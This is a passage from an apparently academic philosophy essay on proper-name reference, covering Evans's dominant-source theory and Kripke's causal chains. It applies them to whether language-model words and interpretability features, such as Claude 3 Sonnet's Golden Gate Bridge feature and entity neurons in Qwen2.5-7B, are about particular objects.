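Evans's more famous example is Madagascar. *Proper name change* (1998) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. "Madagascar" was originally the name of a part of the African mainland.
2. Marco Polo wrongly applied it to the island, though he thought he was following local usage.
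3. A chain of communication connected him to the mainland, so on Kripke's account the name, as he used it, referred to part of the mainland.
4. A chain also connects us to Marco Polo, so the name should still refer to part of the mainland today.
5. But it refers to the island.

*Madagascar revisited* (2014) complicates this story by dating the decisive change to the sixteenth century, long after Marco Polo's death. The argument would work just as well if the story were invented, and Evans did invent a similar one, in which someone accidentally switches two babies and each grows up with the other's name.

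To explain such changes, Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, rather than to whatever it was first introduced to name. What people today believe about Madagascar comes overwhelmingly from the island, through the people who have lived there, visited it and mapped it. The name therefore refers to the island, even if many of these beliefs are false.

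Evans gives some pieces of information more weight than others, so the dominant source need not be the object that supplied the most pieces. He illustrates the idea with a youth nicknamed Turnip, who leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the village elders call him Turnip because they believe the youth has come back. Evans says the elders are mistaken about who the hermit is. Younger villagers pick up the name from them, and eventually the elders die. If the elders have passed on little about the youth, almost everything the younger villagers associate with "Turnip" comes from the hermit, and it has become his name. If they have passed on a great deal, it may still be the youth's name, and the younger villagers would admit, on learning the facts, that the hermit isn't Turnip.

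The table compares what the three accounts imply about the referent in each case.

| Case | Object that fits the description | Object at the start of the chain | Dominant source of the speakers' information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feynman", for Kripke's man | Nobody in particular | Feynman | Feynman |
| "Gödel", if Schmidt found the proof | Schmidt | Gödel | Gödel |
| "Madagascar" today | The island | Part of the mainland | The island |
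| "Turnip", if the elders passed on little | The hermit | The youth | The hermit |
| "Peano", for Luke | Gödel | Peano | Gödel, if we count only Luke's information |

Evans wanted his account to imply that "Madagascar" names the island but "Gödel" does not name Schmidt. On his account, "Gödel" does not name Schmidt because what people associate with the name comes mainly from what Gödel did, including taking credit for Schmidt's work. *Madagascar revisited* explains the difference between the two cases by distinguishing beliefs and intentions about a particular object from those about whatever fits a description. Sailors who used "Madagascar" for the island presumably intended to talk about that particular island, but people who say "Gödel" have no such intention about Schmidt.

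Luke is a harder case for Evans. The false sentence that Luke read presumably derives from a garbled report of Gödel's proof, so everything he associates with "Peano" comes from what Gödel did. Evans can reply that someone like Luke intends above all to use the name as other people do, and that most of what those people associate with it comes from Peano. But then Peano is the dominant source only of the community's information as a whole, and Luke's own reference depends on an intention, as it does on Kripke's account.

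Sainsbury defends Kripke by denying that "Madagascar" ever changed its referent. On his view, there are two names that sound the same, one for the place on the mainland and one for the island. Similarly, David Hume and the philosopher David Kaplan share a first name in one sense, but in another sense they have different names that happen to sound the same. Marco Polo intended to join the existing practice, failed, and started a new one by accident, so the chain from the mainland to us was broken. This rescues Kripke's account but leaves it unclear how to tell when someone has failed to join a practice, which Sainsbury admits is harder to spell out than it looks. The best evidence that Marco Polo's successors had a new name is that they were getting their information from the island, the same fact Evans appeals to.

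### Referring to someone without thinking about them

In *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans accepted that Kripke's man refers to Feynman but denied that the man can think about Feynman. A person can learn to use a name just by hearing it in sentences, and the name then refers to its bearer even if the person cannot identify the bearer. To think about the bearer, the person must also satisfy Russell's Principle.

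This distinction goes with another, between producers and consumers of a name. Producers use the name in their dealings with its bearer, so they can usually tell the bearer from other people. Consumers, like Kripke's man who uses "Feynman", add no new information and depend on what the producers have found out.

It sometimes seems possible to say something without being able to think it. If a friend teaches you when to utter a sentence in a language you don't understand, you arguably say what the sentence means, but you don't think it. Another of Evans's examples is a blindfolded person who, with several people nearby, points in some direction and says "That person is F". The words may refer to whoever is in that direction, but the speaker has no idea who that is.

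Grush defends the distinction by asking whether you would come to have a belief about someone by silently repeating a foreign sentence that contains their name, if the sentence were meaningless sound to you. You would not, so thinking can't be the same as talking to yourself, and an account of how names refer is not automatically an account of how thoughts do. In Grush's reading, Evans traced the photograph model to a confusion between the two kinds of account. Kripke had shown that the right causal connection is sufficient for a name to refer, and others had shown that a causal connection is often necessary for a thought to be about an object. Some philosophers combined these claims and concluded that a causal connection is sufficient for a thought to be about an object.

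Sainsbury argues that Evans cannot require so much more for thinking about someone than for using their name. Suppose a lecturer tells a class of beginners that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist philosopher. The students can now use the name, and they write essays. Evans has to allow that some of them refer to Hume throughout without once thinking about him, but nobody marking the essays could tell these students from the rest. Sainsbury thinks this is because there is no such difference between them. Learning a name in the usual way is also unlike reciting a sentence in a language one doesn't know, because the students understand what they are writing.

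Sainsbury also argues that we use names to refer to people intentionally, and that to have an intention regarding a person is already to think about that person. Evans has an answer, because Koch's analysis of the intention shows that a student need only intend to refer to whoever the lecturer is referring to. Arguably, such an intention is not about Hume in particular, just as Tom's belief about the oldest European is not about Giuseppe.

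A harder problem for Evans is that Russell's Principle may be too easy to satisfy, as in the case of the man with amnesia. Kripke's man can say what he would ask Feynman if they met, so he seems to know what it would be for Feynman to be the person in front of him. If this knowledge satisfies the principle, he can think about Feynman even though he can't tell Feynman from Gell-Mann. If it doesn't, Evans has to explain why not, and Sainsbury can't find a plausible explanation.

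Russell did have a reason for separating what we say from what we think. He held that when we say "Bismarck was an astute diplomatist", we would like to assert something about Bismarck himself, but can only think of him by a description such as "the first chancellor of the German Empire", because he believed we can think directly only about what we immediately experience. According to Sainsbury, no one accepts Russell's assumptions any more. Many philosophers accept that someone who defers to other people about the word "arthritis" thereby thinks about arthritis, and does not merely mention it. Evans would have to explain why deferring to others about a name does not likewise let a speaker think about the person named.

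Sainsbury makes a good case that people who understand a name can think about its bearer. But the students can think about Hume because they learned his name from people who already used it. This gives us no reason to expect the same of a state that does not involve a name.

### Do a language model's words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen use the story of Luke to answer an argument about language models. A model that processes only text receives only strings of symbols, and their arrangement does not determine what they refer to, so it seems that the model's own words cannot refer to anything.

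"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" compares two instances of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants at a picnic happen to leave a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence, and at the same moment Luke sends it in a text message. Only Luke's message is about Peano. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, so his knowledge can't explain the difference. His message is about Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Developers train language models on text from the same community. The model's input therefore consists of strings whose history connects them to Peano, whether or not the model has access to that history.

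It also wouldn't matter if the model couldn't discriminate the objects it names. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we take the statement to be false, so "beech" must still refer to beeches when they use it.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and they don't claim to have proved that the words do refer. To support the view that a model does belong, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen that shows text and lets him reply. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to discuss Peano, most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano. But we may be willing to count Izzy as a speaker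 because he is a human being who wants to get out. Someone who doubts that a model wants or intends anything will not find the comparison convincing.

### The missing intention

In Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. The philosopher Fintan Mallory objects that any causal chain connecting a chatbot's words to its training data "is not secured by intentional repetitions on the part of the machine". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that we shouldn't demand more of a model than of a small child, who uses names successfully without any clear idea of reference or a community. At most, the child has an implicit intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

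Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no intentions, and holds that their words refer anyway. In Koch's view, Kripke required the intention only to ensure that a new speaker uses a name the way others have used it. A language model's design ensures this, because developers build the model to use words as people use them in the training text. Once a name is in place, Kripke's account requires only that the speaker does not decide to use it differently, and a system that can't form intentions can't decide to do that.

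The continuity is looser than Koch suggests. If a user asks for a story about an aardvark named Napoleon, "Napoleon" in the model's story will not refer to the emperor. Many names also have several bearers. "Tom Jones", for example, names a singer, a lyricist and the hero of an eighteenth-century novel. A model trained on text about all three inherits, at best, several practices of using the name rather than a single referent, and it has to follow the right practice in each context, much as human speakers do.

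*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's account of training altogether. On this view, the training text only supplies data about which words tend to follow which. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books makes no use of what Kant meant, and a model's relation to its training text is similar. The paper concludes that models do not join chains of communication, and that their words refer because the designers intended to build a system that gives true and relevant answers. A thermostat has no intentions either, but its display can give a true statement of the temperature because its makers designed it to.

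The essay supports its description of training partly by quoting ChatGPT's own explanations of how it works, which are weak evidence. The comparison with counting also goes too far, because the number of times "and" occurs does not depend on which philosopher a passage is about, while the words likely to follow "Gödel" depend heavily on what people have written about Gödel.

One of the essay's examples shows a problem with the appeal to designers. A father and son, both named Samuel, share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message for "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, though no one at the bank is thinking of either. It refers to him because he once filled in a form at the bank, which connects the message to him. The designers of a language model have never heard of most of the people it can name. If their general intention to build a truthful system is to give "Peano"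 a particular referent, something has to connect the word to Peano, and the obvious candidate is the training text. The designers' intentions may therefore replace the speaker's intention in Kripke's account, but not the causal chain.

### A less human-centred theory

Cappelen and Dever think that existing causal theories focus too much on how humans happen to refer to things. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates loan applicants and gives a woman named Lucie a poor score. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything, and it has no intention to use a word as others do. On Kripke's account as it stands, nothing connects its output to Lucie. But surely aliens could refer to things without having anything like our bodies or our conversations. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose to look for a more general pattern, of which human reference is just one instance.

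Their account of names starts from Evans. SmartCredit receives a large set of data about an applicant, and it refers to the dominant source of these data. If that source is Lucie, the output means that Lucie is a high risk, and not just that someone with such data is. This holds even if a few of the data come from another person by mistake. Koch makes a similar proposal for language models, in which the relevant information is statistical data about the words that occur around a name. The name then refers to the dominant source of what the writers of the training text associated with it.

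To decide what counts as dominant, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. They propose that we interpret a system in the way that gives its users the most knowledge. In one of their examples, developers feed a system economic data from the whole United States, and it reports that the economy is doing well. Over time it comes to rely mainly on the data from California, so its reports might now be about the national economy or California's. They think the answer can depend on whether the users care more about precise or general knowledge, and on what they intend to do with it.

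This may be acceptable for a tool that exists to inform its users, but it would be odd for a feature. Two groups of researchers with different aims could assign different referents to the same feature, and both could be right. Most researchers who label a feature presumably think they are learning something about the network that doesn't depend on what they want to know.

### A feature is not a word

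All these arguments concern a system's outputs. Koch, like Mandelkern and Linzen, doesn't try to settle whether a model itself, as opposed to the words it produces, refers to anything. Cappelen and Dever begin with outputs and leave for later work the internal states that never appear as output, which include features.

People were already using the name "Barack Obama" to refer to Obama before anyone trained a language model, so training only had to preserve an existing connection. A direction in a model's activations has no earlier users because it forms during training, and no speaker has ever passed it on to another. Researchers can label it "Golden Gate Bridge", and their label refers to the bridge because it is a phrase of English. But the label doesn't make the feature about the bridge, just as writing "Golden Gate Bridge" under a photograph of the 25 de Abril Bridge doesn't make it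 a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Evans's notion of a dominant source is the easiest part of these accounts to apply to a feature, because it concerns a body of information rather than the history of a word. But when Luke's own information came from the wrong man, Evans could appeal to Luke's intention to use the name as others do. A feature has no such intention, though training might give it a function that plays a similar role. We would also have to decide which information belongs to the feature and, if it draws on texts about several bridges, how to weigh those sources, for which Evans gave no exact rule even in the case of names.

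## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The researchers wanted to establish that the bridge is reliably present in the text when this feature is active, which they call specificity, and that changing the activation by hand changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the label. They picked this feature and three others because their meanings looked straightforward, so the results do not show how well labels fit features in general.

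### What activates the feature

To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of the feature from the autoencoder's training text. They asked another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, to score each one from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the label cleanly matched the words on which the feature was active, and a 2 meant that it matched them loosely. A 1 meant that the label was vaguely related to those words or related to text some distance away, and a 0 meant that it was irrelevant to the whole passage.

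The strongest activations scored highly, and almost all of them were on references to the bridge. Scores fell as the activations got weaker. Weak activations occurred on passages about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The strength of an activation might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

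A strong response to a passage about a different bridge isn't necessarily an error. One of the excerpts that most activated the feature describes a bridge, probably the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, that "is often compared to the Golden Gate Bridge" because of its colouring. Since the passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge by name, a feature for that bridge ought to be active there. Tests of the feature on look-alikes therefore have to use passages that leave out the comparison.

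The feature doesn't depend on the English name. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. These results count against the idea that the feature is about a string of letters. They aren't yet evidence that it is about this particular bridge rather than a type of bridge, because a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge is also a picture of a big red suspension bridge.

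### Turning the feature up

In the steering test, Templeton and colleagues used prompts on which the feature would normally be inactive and held it at ten times its highest observed activation. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The same week, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of the model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic, when a user asked how to spend $10, this "Golden Gate Claude" recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. If a user asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably say the Golden Gate Bridge.

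Steering showed that the feature can affect the output, which a list of activating texts could not have shown. It is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary levels, because it set the feature to ten times its maximum, and no ordinary text does that. Steering can also produce a bridge in the output without using a feature for a bridge. When the researchers turned up a feature for transport infrastructure in general, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, the model mentioned a bridge that it would otherwise have left out.

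### How much the weak activations matter

Critics soon pointed out that the study's own scores can make the label look wrong. Most of the feature's activations are weak, and Opus judged the Golden Gate Bridge irrelevant to the median passage on which the feature is active. The label describes the feature's strongest activations, which are rare.

Templeton and colleagues had already replied that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour and that very weak ones probably mean little. Counting every activation equally does exaggerate the problem. In an invented example, a feature is active on 100 words, with an activation of 10 on the 20 words that refer to the bridge and 0.5 on the 80 that have nothing to do with it. The bridge words account for only 20 per cent of the activations but 83 per cent of the total activation (200 of 240 units).

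They also note that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. But this is evidence about the autoencoder, and later layers of the model might still use the weak activations. The feature seems to be about one bridge if the threshold is high and about landmarks if it is low. Unless something in the network determines the threshold, researchers who choose one are also choosing what the feature is about.

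Even the strong activations are weaker evidence than they appear, because text about the Golden Gate Bridge is so common. Let *p*G and *p*L be the shares of the text that are about the Golden Gate Bridge and the Lisbon bridge, and let *r*G and *r*L be the chances that such text strongly activates the feature. Leaving all other subjects aside, the share of strong activations that are about the Golden Gate Bridge is

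$$\frac{p_G\,r_G}{p_G\,r_G+p_L\,r_L}$$

Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge comes up 50 times as often as the other bridge and the feature responds equally to both, so that *r*G = *r*L. The share is then 50/51, or 98 per cent, even though the feature does not discriminate between the two bridges. This is because specificity depends on how common each subject is as well as on how the feature responds to it, and discrimination depends only on the responses. Similar bridges turned up among the weaker activations, which suggests that the feature responds to them less. To find out how much less, researchers would have to give it equal numbers of passages about each bridge.

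### Later tests of how well features match concepts

Specificity has a counterpart, sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates when its supposed subject is present. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check. For a larger test, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts with the same meaning-related properties as the texts that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. Many features that looked easy to interpret often stayed inactive. Human judges confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones, so poor imitations don't explain the result. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, in all seven varieties studied.

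*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders do better on a different test: they are better at giving concepts separate units. The test measures how much the most active units for different concepts overlap. In one of the original models, nearly 9 per cent of the most active neurons were common to all 14 concepts in the DBpedia data set. A larger autoencoder may therefore produce features that respond to fewer wrong things but also miss more of the right ones. A "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that missed many mentions of the bridge could still be about it, just as a person can think about a friend they sometimes fail to recognise. But its label would be a poor guide to when the model is processing something about the bridge.

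Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested hundreds of autoencoders and weighted features by dominance, meaning a feature's share of the total activation of all features on an input. In autoencoders with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the total. The most dominant features were systematically harder to interpret than the others, and more of them were near-duplicates. So the features that contribute most overall tend to have the worst labels, even though the bridge feature's label fits its strongest activations best.

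Zhang and Wang also describe how a test can miss a second meaning. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, and both are rare in the text, a random sample may contain neither, so the test won't show what activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by scoring passages on which the feature was active, but a thousand such passages may still not include a rare look-alike.

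### A mistake or a broader meaning?

Suppose the feature is weakly active on a description of the Lisbon bridge that doesn't mention San Francisco. This looks like a mistake if the feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge, but not if it is about "the Golden Gate Bridge or a bridge like it". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because we can always turn an apparent error into a correct response by adding an "or" to the content. In the earlier example of a horse in poor light that triggers a state for dogs, the state could mean "dog or horse in poor light".

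Another possibility is that a weak activation indicates only that the text is related to the Golden Gate Bridge. That would be true of many passages about its look-alike in Lisbon, so the feature could be about the Golden Gate Bridge alone, and its weak activation on those passages would not be an error.

Templeton and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they counted which people and places had features. They would count a feature described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" as a feature for Feynman, but only barely. They would not count one described with "such as" instead of "especially". Either feature might also respond to Gell-Mann, and would then be in much the same position as Kripke's man in the market place.

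Discrimination alone doesn't settle whether the feature's weak responses to a look-alike are errors. If the feature had an activation of 8 on every passage about the Golden Gate Bridge and 1 on every passage about the Lisbon bridge, it would score a perfect 1 on the measure of discrimination, whether or not its responses to the Lisbon bridge were errors. If a feature is about whatever it separates from everything else, it is about exactly the things that activate it, and it can never be wrong. Evans avoids this result because he also requires the object to be the source of the information.

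Causal origin gives different answers depending on whether we apply it to one activation or to the feature as a lasting part of the network. A single activation, like a single photograph, would be about whichever bridge the passage is about, so the response to the Lisbon passage would be about the Lisbon bridge, and again there would be no error. The feature is more like the memory of a steel ball. If text about the Golden Gate Bridge did most to shape it, that bridge is its dominant source, and the feature is misapplied to Lisbon just as the man with amnesia would misapply his memory to Monday's ball. But origin alone doesn't explain why the feature is about the bridge and not about another cause of the same text, such as a guidebook.

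On a teleosemantic theory, the feature's response to another bridge is an error if its function is to carry information about the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Carrying information and having been selected to carry it

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the most detailed account of this kind for language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about anything outside language, regardless of how people interpret them. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding", such as a word's links to perception or to other words. The one they consider essential is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the essential kind but regards the problem as still unsolved.

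Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition is that a state must carry information about the thing, and that the system must use the state because it carries that information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and someone who sees smoke can use it to find a fire. They think a language model can meet this condition through the people who wrote its training text, just as most of us can think about enriched uranium only because of what others have told us.

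Causation alone isn't enough for representation, and information in this sense can't be wrong. The second condition is therefore that a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying the information. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. A heart that stops is failing to perform that function. Cells in the brain's visual cortex have the function of detecting edges for a similar reason. They misrepresent when they respond to edges that aren't there, as they do in an optical illusion called Kanizsa's triangle. A state can even misrepresent most of the time, since an animal may be safest with a predator detector that gives many false alarms.

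In a language model, training takes the place of natural selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model according to people's judgments of its answers. People often judge answers partly on factual accuracy, which depends on the world. Internal states that help the model give true answers tend to survive this stage because of the information they carry.

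Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in a huge number of ways, so keeping track of the situation is more efficient than memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Its activations contained directions for whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When researchers edited the activations to switch a piece from one side to the other, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this happens in ordinary language models only in limited areas, because most text doesn't follow strict rules as a game does.

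Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random initial settings happen to match those of a trained model exactly. Because history matters on their account, they hold that the untrained model's internal states represent nothing. If the trained model were Claude 3 Sonnet, the untrained one would have a feature that responded to the same texts and had the same effects, but that feature would not be about the bridge. On this account, then, discriminating an object, however well, isn't sufficient for a feature to be about it.

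*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes an account of function that doesn't depend on history. A system's function comes from what people design, deploy or use it for, and a component's function is whatever it contributes to that, even if those people don't know about the component. For example, Roman builders used a concrete that lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fracture. Forming these structures was the minerals' function, though no Roman knew about it. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions could likewise have components with the function of carrying information about San Francisco's bridge, and so could its accidental twin once people began to use it. The paper argues that this account suits interpretability research, which is mostly about how a model performs in use now. But the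 function of the bridge feature would then vary with what users want, a difficulty that also arose for Cappelen and Dever's proposal.

### Does training select for information about one bridge?

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't try to settle exactly which content a state has. In a footnote, they call traditional worries about this misguided if we treat theories of representation as scientific theories. They also suggested in a 2026 Brains Blog post that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien" and may not match human concepts. Their two conditions could therefore show that the feature represents something in the world without settling whether that thing is one bridge.

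Training rewards a model for distinguishing the bridges that occur in its text. After a description of a big red suspension bridge, the next words might be "San Francisco" or "Lisbon", and a model that mixes up the bridges will predict them badly. Later in training, answering a question about the Golden Gate Bridge with a fact about the Lisbon bridge would count as an error. But Claude 3 Sonnet may have been trained on too few such questions to affect this feature.

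There is no such pressure to distinguish the bridge from a perfect replica that nobody has written about. A state that tracked any bridge with the right properties would have helped the model just as much as one that tracked the original. If function depended on which differences could have affected training, the feature would be about a type of bridge. But theories of this kind usually base function on what actually happened. The successes that explain why the model has the feature all involved text that traces back to one bridge, so the feature's function can be to carry information about that bridge alone. In this explanation, though, the origin of the text determines which bridge the feature is about, while selection provides the standard by which a response can be wrong.

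It is also unclear whether the model's training selected the feature, since researchers found it afterwards with an autoencoder. Whether an autoencoder has a feature for an object depends heavily on how often the text mentions that object. In the largest autoencoder, only about 12 million of the 34 million features were active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had about an even chance of having a feature if it appeared roughly once in every 12 million tokens. A bridge mentioned less often might therefore have no feature, as was the case for many London boroughs. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account applies to the Golden Gate Bridge feature only if the autoencoder found a direction that the model already used.

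The account at least suggests an experiment. Researchers could set the feature to zero on passages about similar bridges, where it is weakly active, and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do, the weak activations are useful there, and training may have favoured them for that reason, so it would be hard to call them mistakes. If the predictions stay the same or improve, the weak activations are more like by-products, such as the noise of the heart, or like errors.

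### Rhee's argument for a derivative kind of reference

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) argues that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is evidence of a machine's own kind of reference, derived from ours. Rhee objects to the common picture of reference as a hook between one word and one thing. We can't look into other people's minds, so when we judge that someone is referring to Paris, we go by whether they can tell it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections, draw sensible inferences and keep to the subject. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. People leave traces of these profiles in the text they write, and training turns the traces into numerical relations inside a model.

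The argument from the bridge feature then has four steps:

1. The model receives the bridge's name as a sequence of tokens, and nobody gives it a single symbol for the bridge.
2. The feature corresponds to the whole expression, not to "Golden", "Gate" or "Bridge" separately. The model has therefore bound the tokens into a profile of one entity.
3. Turning up the feature makes the model write about the bridge, so the feature plays a part in the model's computation and is not just a label that researchers have imposed.
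4. The model therefore has a derivative form of reference, although it has never perceived the bridge and doesn't understand the name as a person does.

The second step doesn't get us to a particular object. A model could bind the words "suspension bridge" into a unit just as well, but they stand for a kind of bridge. One of the other three features that Templeton and colleagues examined closely was for brain sciences, a subject rather than an entity.

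The third step answers the worry that the feature merely correlates with the bridge. But steering works on general features too. When Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of a feature for errors in computer code, the model produced an error message for code that was correct. The feature affected the model's output, even though it was not about any particular error.

The steered model writes "Golden Gate Bridge", which, like a researcher's label, refers to what it does because of how English speakers use the name. If a faulty printer added "Golden Gate Bridge" to every page, the part that caused the name to appear would not refer to anything. The model's answers about its own appearance are also odd if the feature simply lets it refer to the bridge, since people who think about a bridge don't normally conclude that they look like one. At such an extreme setting, the feature may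 just make the model mention the bridge wherever it fits in an answer.

Rhee's notion of a profile suggests a better test, because a profile includes what sets an object apart from others. Researchers could turn up the feature moderately, prevent the model from writing the Golden Gate Bridge's name, and have it describe a bridge. If the description placed the bridge in San Francisco and not in Lisbon, the feature's effect would discriminate between the bridges in those cities. But the feature might still have only the descriptive content "big red suspension bridge in San Francisco". To get from this description to the bridge itself, Rhee needs the claim that the feature's reference is derivative, inherited through a causal chain that runs from the bridge through people's dealings with it to the training text. Steering can show that the model uses information inherited through this chain,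 but the chain has to determine which bridge the information is about.

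## The neuron for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B

Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a direction, with an autoencoder, so the model itself may not use it. A neuron is definitely part of the model. A neuron that responded to mentions of one person and affected what the model could recall about that person would be a simpler example of a feature that seems to be about a particular object. Researchers reported neurons like this in a language model in 2026, about twenty years after neuroscientists reported something similar in the human brain.

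### Neurons for one celebrity

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded neurons in eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The researchers showed each patient about 90 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed several different pictures of each person or thing that had made a neuron fire.

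In one patient, a neuron responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but not to the other 80 pictures. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show her. A photograph and a written name have no simple visual feature in common, so the neuron seemed to respond to the person rather than to a particular way of presenting her.

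Quian Quiroga and colleagues used the same measure of discrimination as Bykov and colleagues, and the Aniston neuron had a perfect score of 1. But the score depends on which pictures count as pictures of Aniston. The neuron did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt, which the researchers counted as pictures of other subjects. Counting them as pictures of Aniston would have lowered the score.

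In another patient, an electrode recorded a group of neurons that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had taken both buildings for the Opera House, so the researchers treated them as one building and calculated a score of 0.97. Although these neurons did not distinguish the Opera House from a look-alike, it seems right to say that they responded to the temple by mistake, because they also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and the patient made the same mistake. Evans could agree that the patient was able to think about the Opera House, since the patient presumably knew that it was in Sydney, but this is an ability of the patient and not of the neurons.

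Later experiments also found that the firing of such neurons depends on what the patient takes a picture to show. When researchers flashed the same picture several times, the neurons fired only when the patient recognised it, according to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014).

### The alternatives nobody tested

The Aniston neuron distinguished her from the subjects of 80 other pictures, but the patient could probably recognise thousands of people and things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues pointed out that half an hour is only long enough to test a tiny fraction of these. They also thought that finding an effective picture so quickly suggested that each neuron responds to more than one thing.

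Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things that might be. Let *a* be the share of all the things a person can recognise to which a given neuron responds. Before looking at the data, they treated every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a neuron then responds to *s* out of *S* things, the probability of each value of *a* is proportional to

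$$a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

They extended this reasoning to groups of neurons recorded simultaneously and applied it to 1,425 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrode could not separate). Under a strict definition of a response, the average estimate of *a* was 0.54 per cent. If an adult can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

This is compatible with the Aniston neuron's perfect score. A neuron that responds to 0.54 per cent of things has about a 58 per cent chance (0.9946¹⁰⁰) of not responding to any of 100 others chosen at random. So if a neuron doesn't respond to any of 100 alternatives, that is weak evidence that it responds to only one thing.

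Rey and colleagues regard the estimate of 50 to 150 as an upper limit, because researchers chose pictures familiar to the patients, which made responses more likely, and would probably miss a neuron that responds to only one or two things. But some neurons respond to two closely related subjects, such as Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who both starred in *Friends*, so testing related subjects would reveal more than testing the same number of random ones.

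Look-alikes are another obvious choice. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) reports that 106 of 928 neurons in the same part of the brain each responded to images within a region of a space of visual features. On average, a region included images from 10 to 15 object categories. Such a neuron would probably respond to anything that looked enough like the image that activates it most.

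So the claim that a neuron responds only to Aniston is always relative to a set of alternatives. The same is true of neurons in language models, although researchers can test those on as many alternatives as they like.

### How to find an entity cell

In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for similar neurons, which they call entity cells, in seven language models. Their clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

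They chose 200 popular entities: 48 people, 82 places, six organisations and 64 others, many of them films. For each entity, they searched the whole model as follows:

1. They gave the model phrases that contained the entity's name, such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and recorded each neuron's activation at the last token of the name.
2. They subtracted the neuron's average activation on 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. The result, *z*, shows how unusual the activation is for that neuron.
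3. They calculated a stability score *S* for every neuron and took the neuron with the highest score as the candidate entity cell.

The stability score is

$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z+\epsilon}$$

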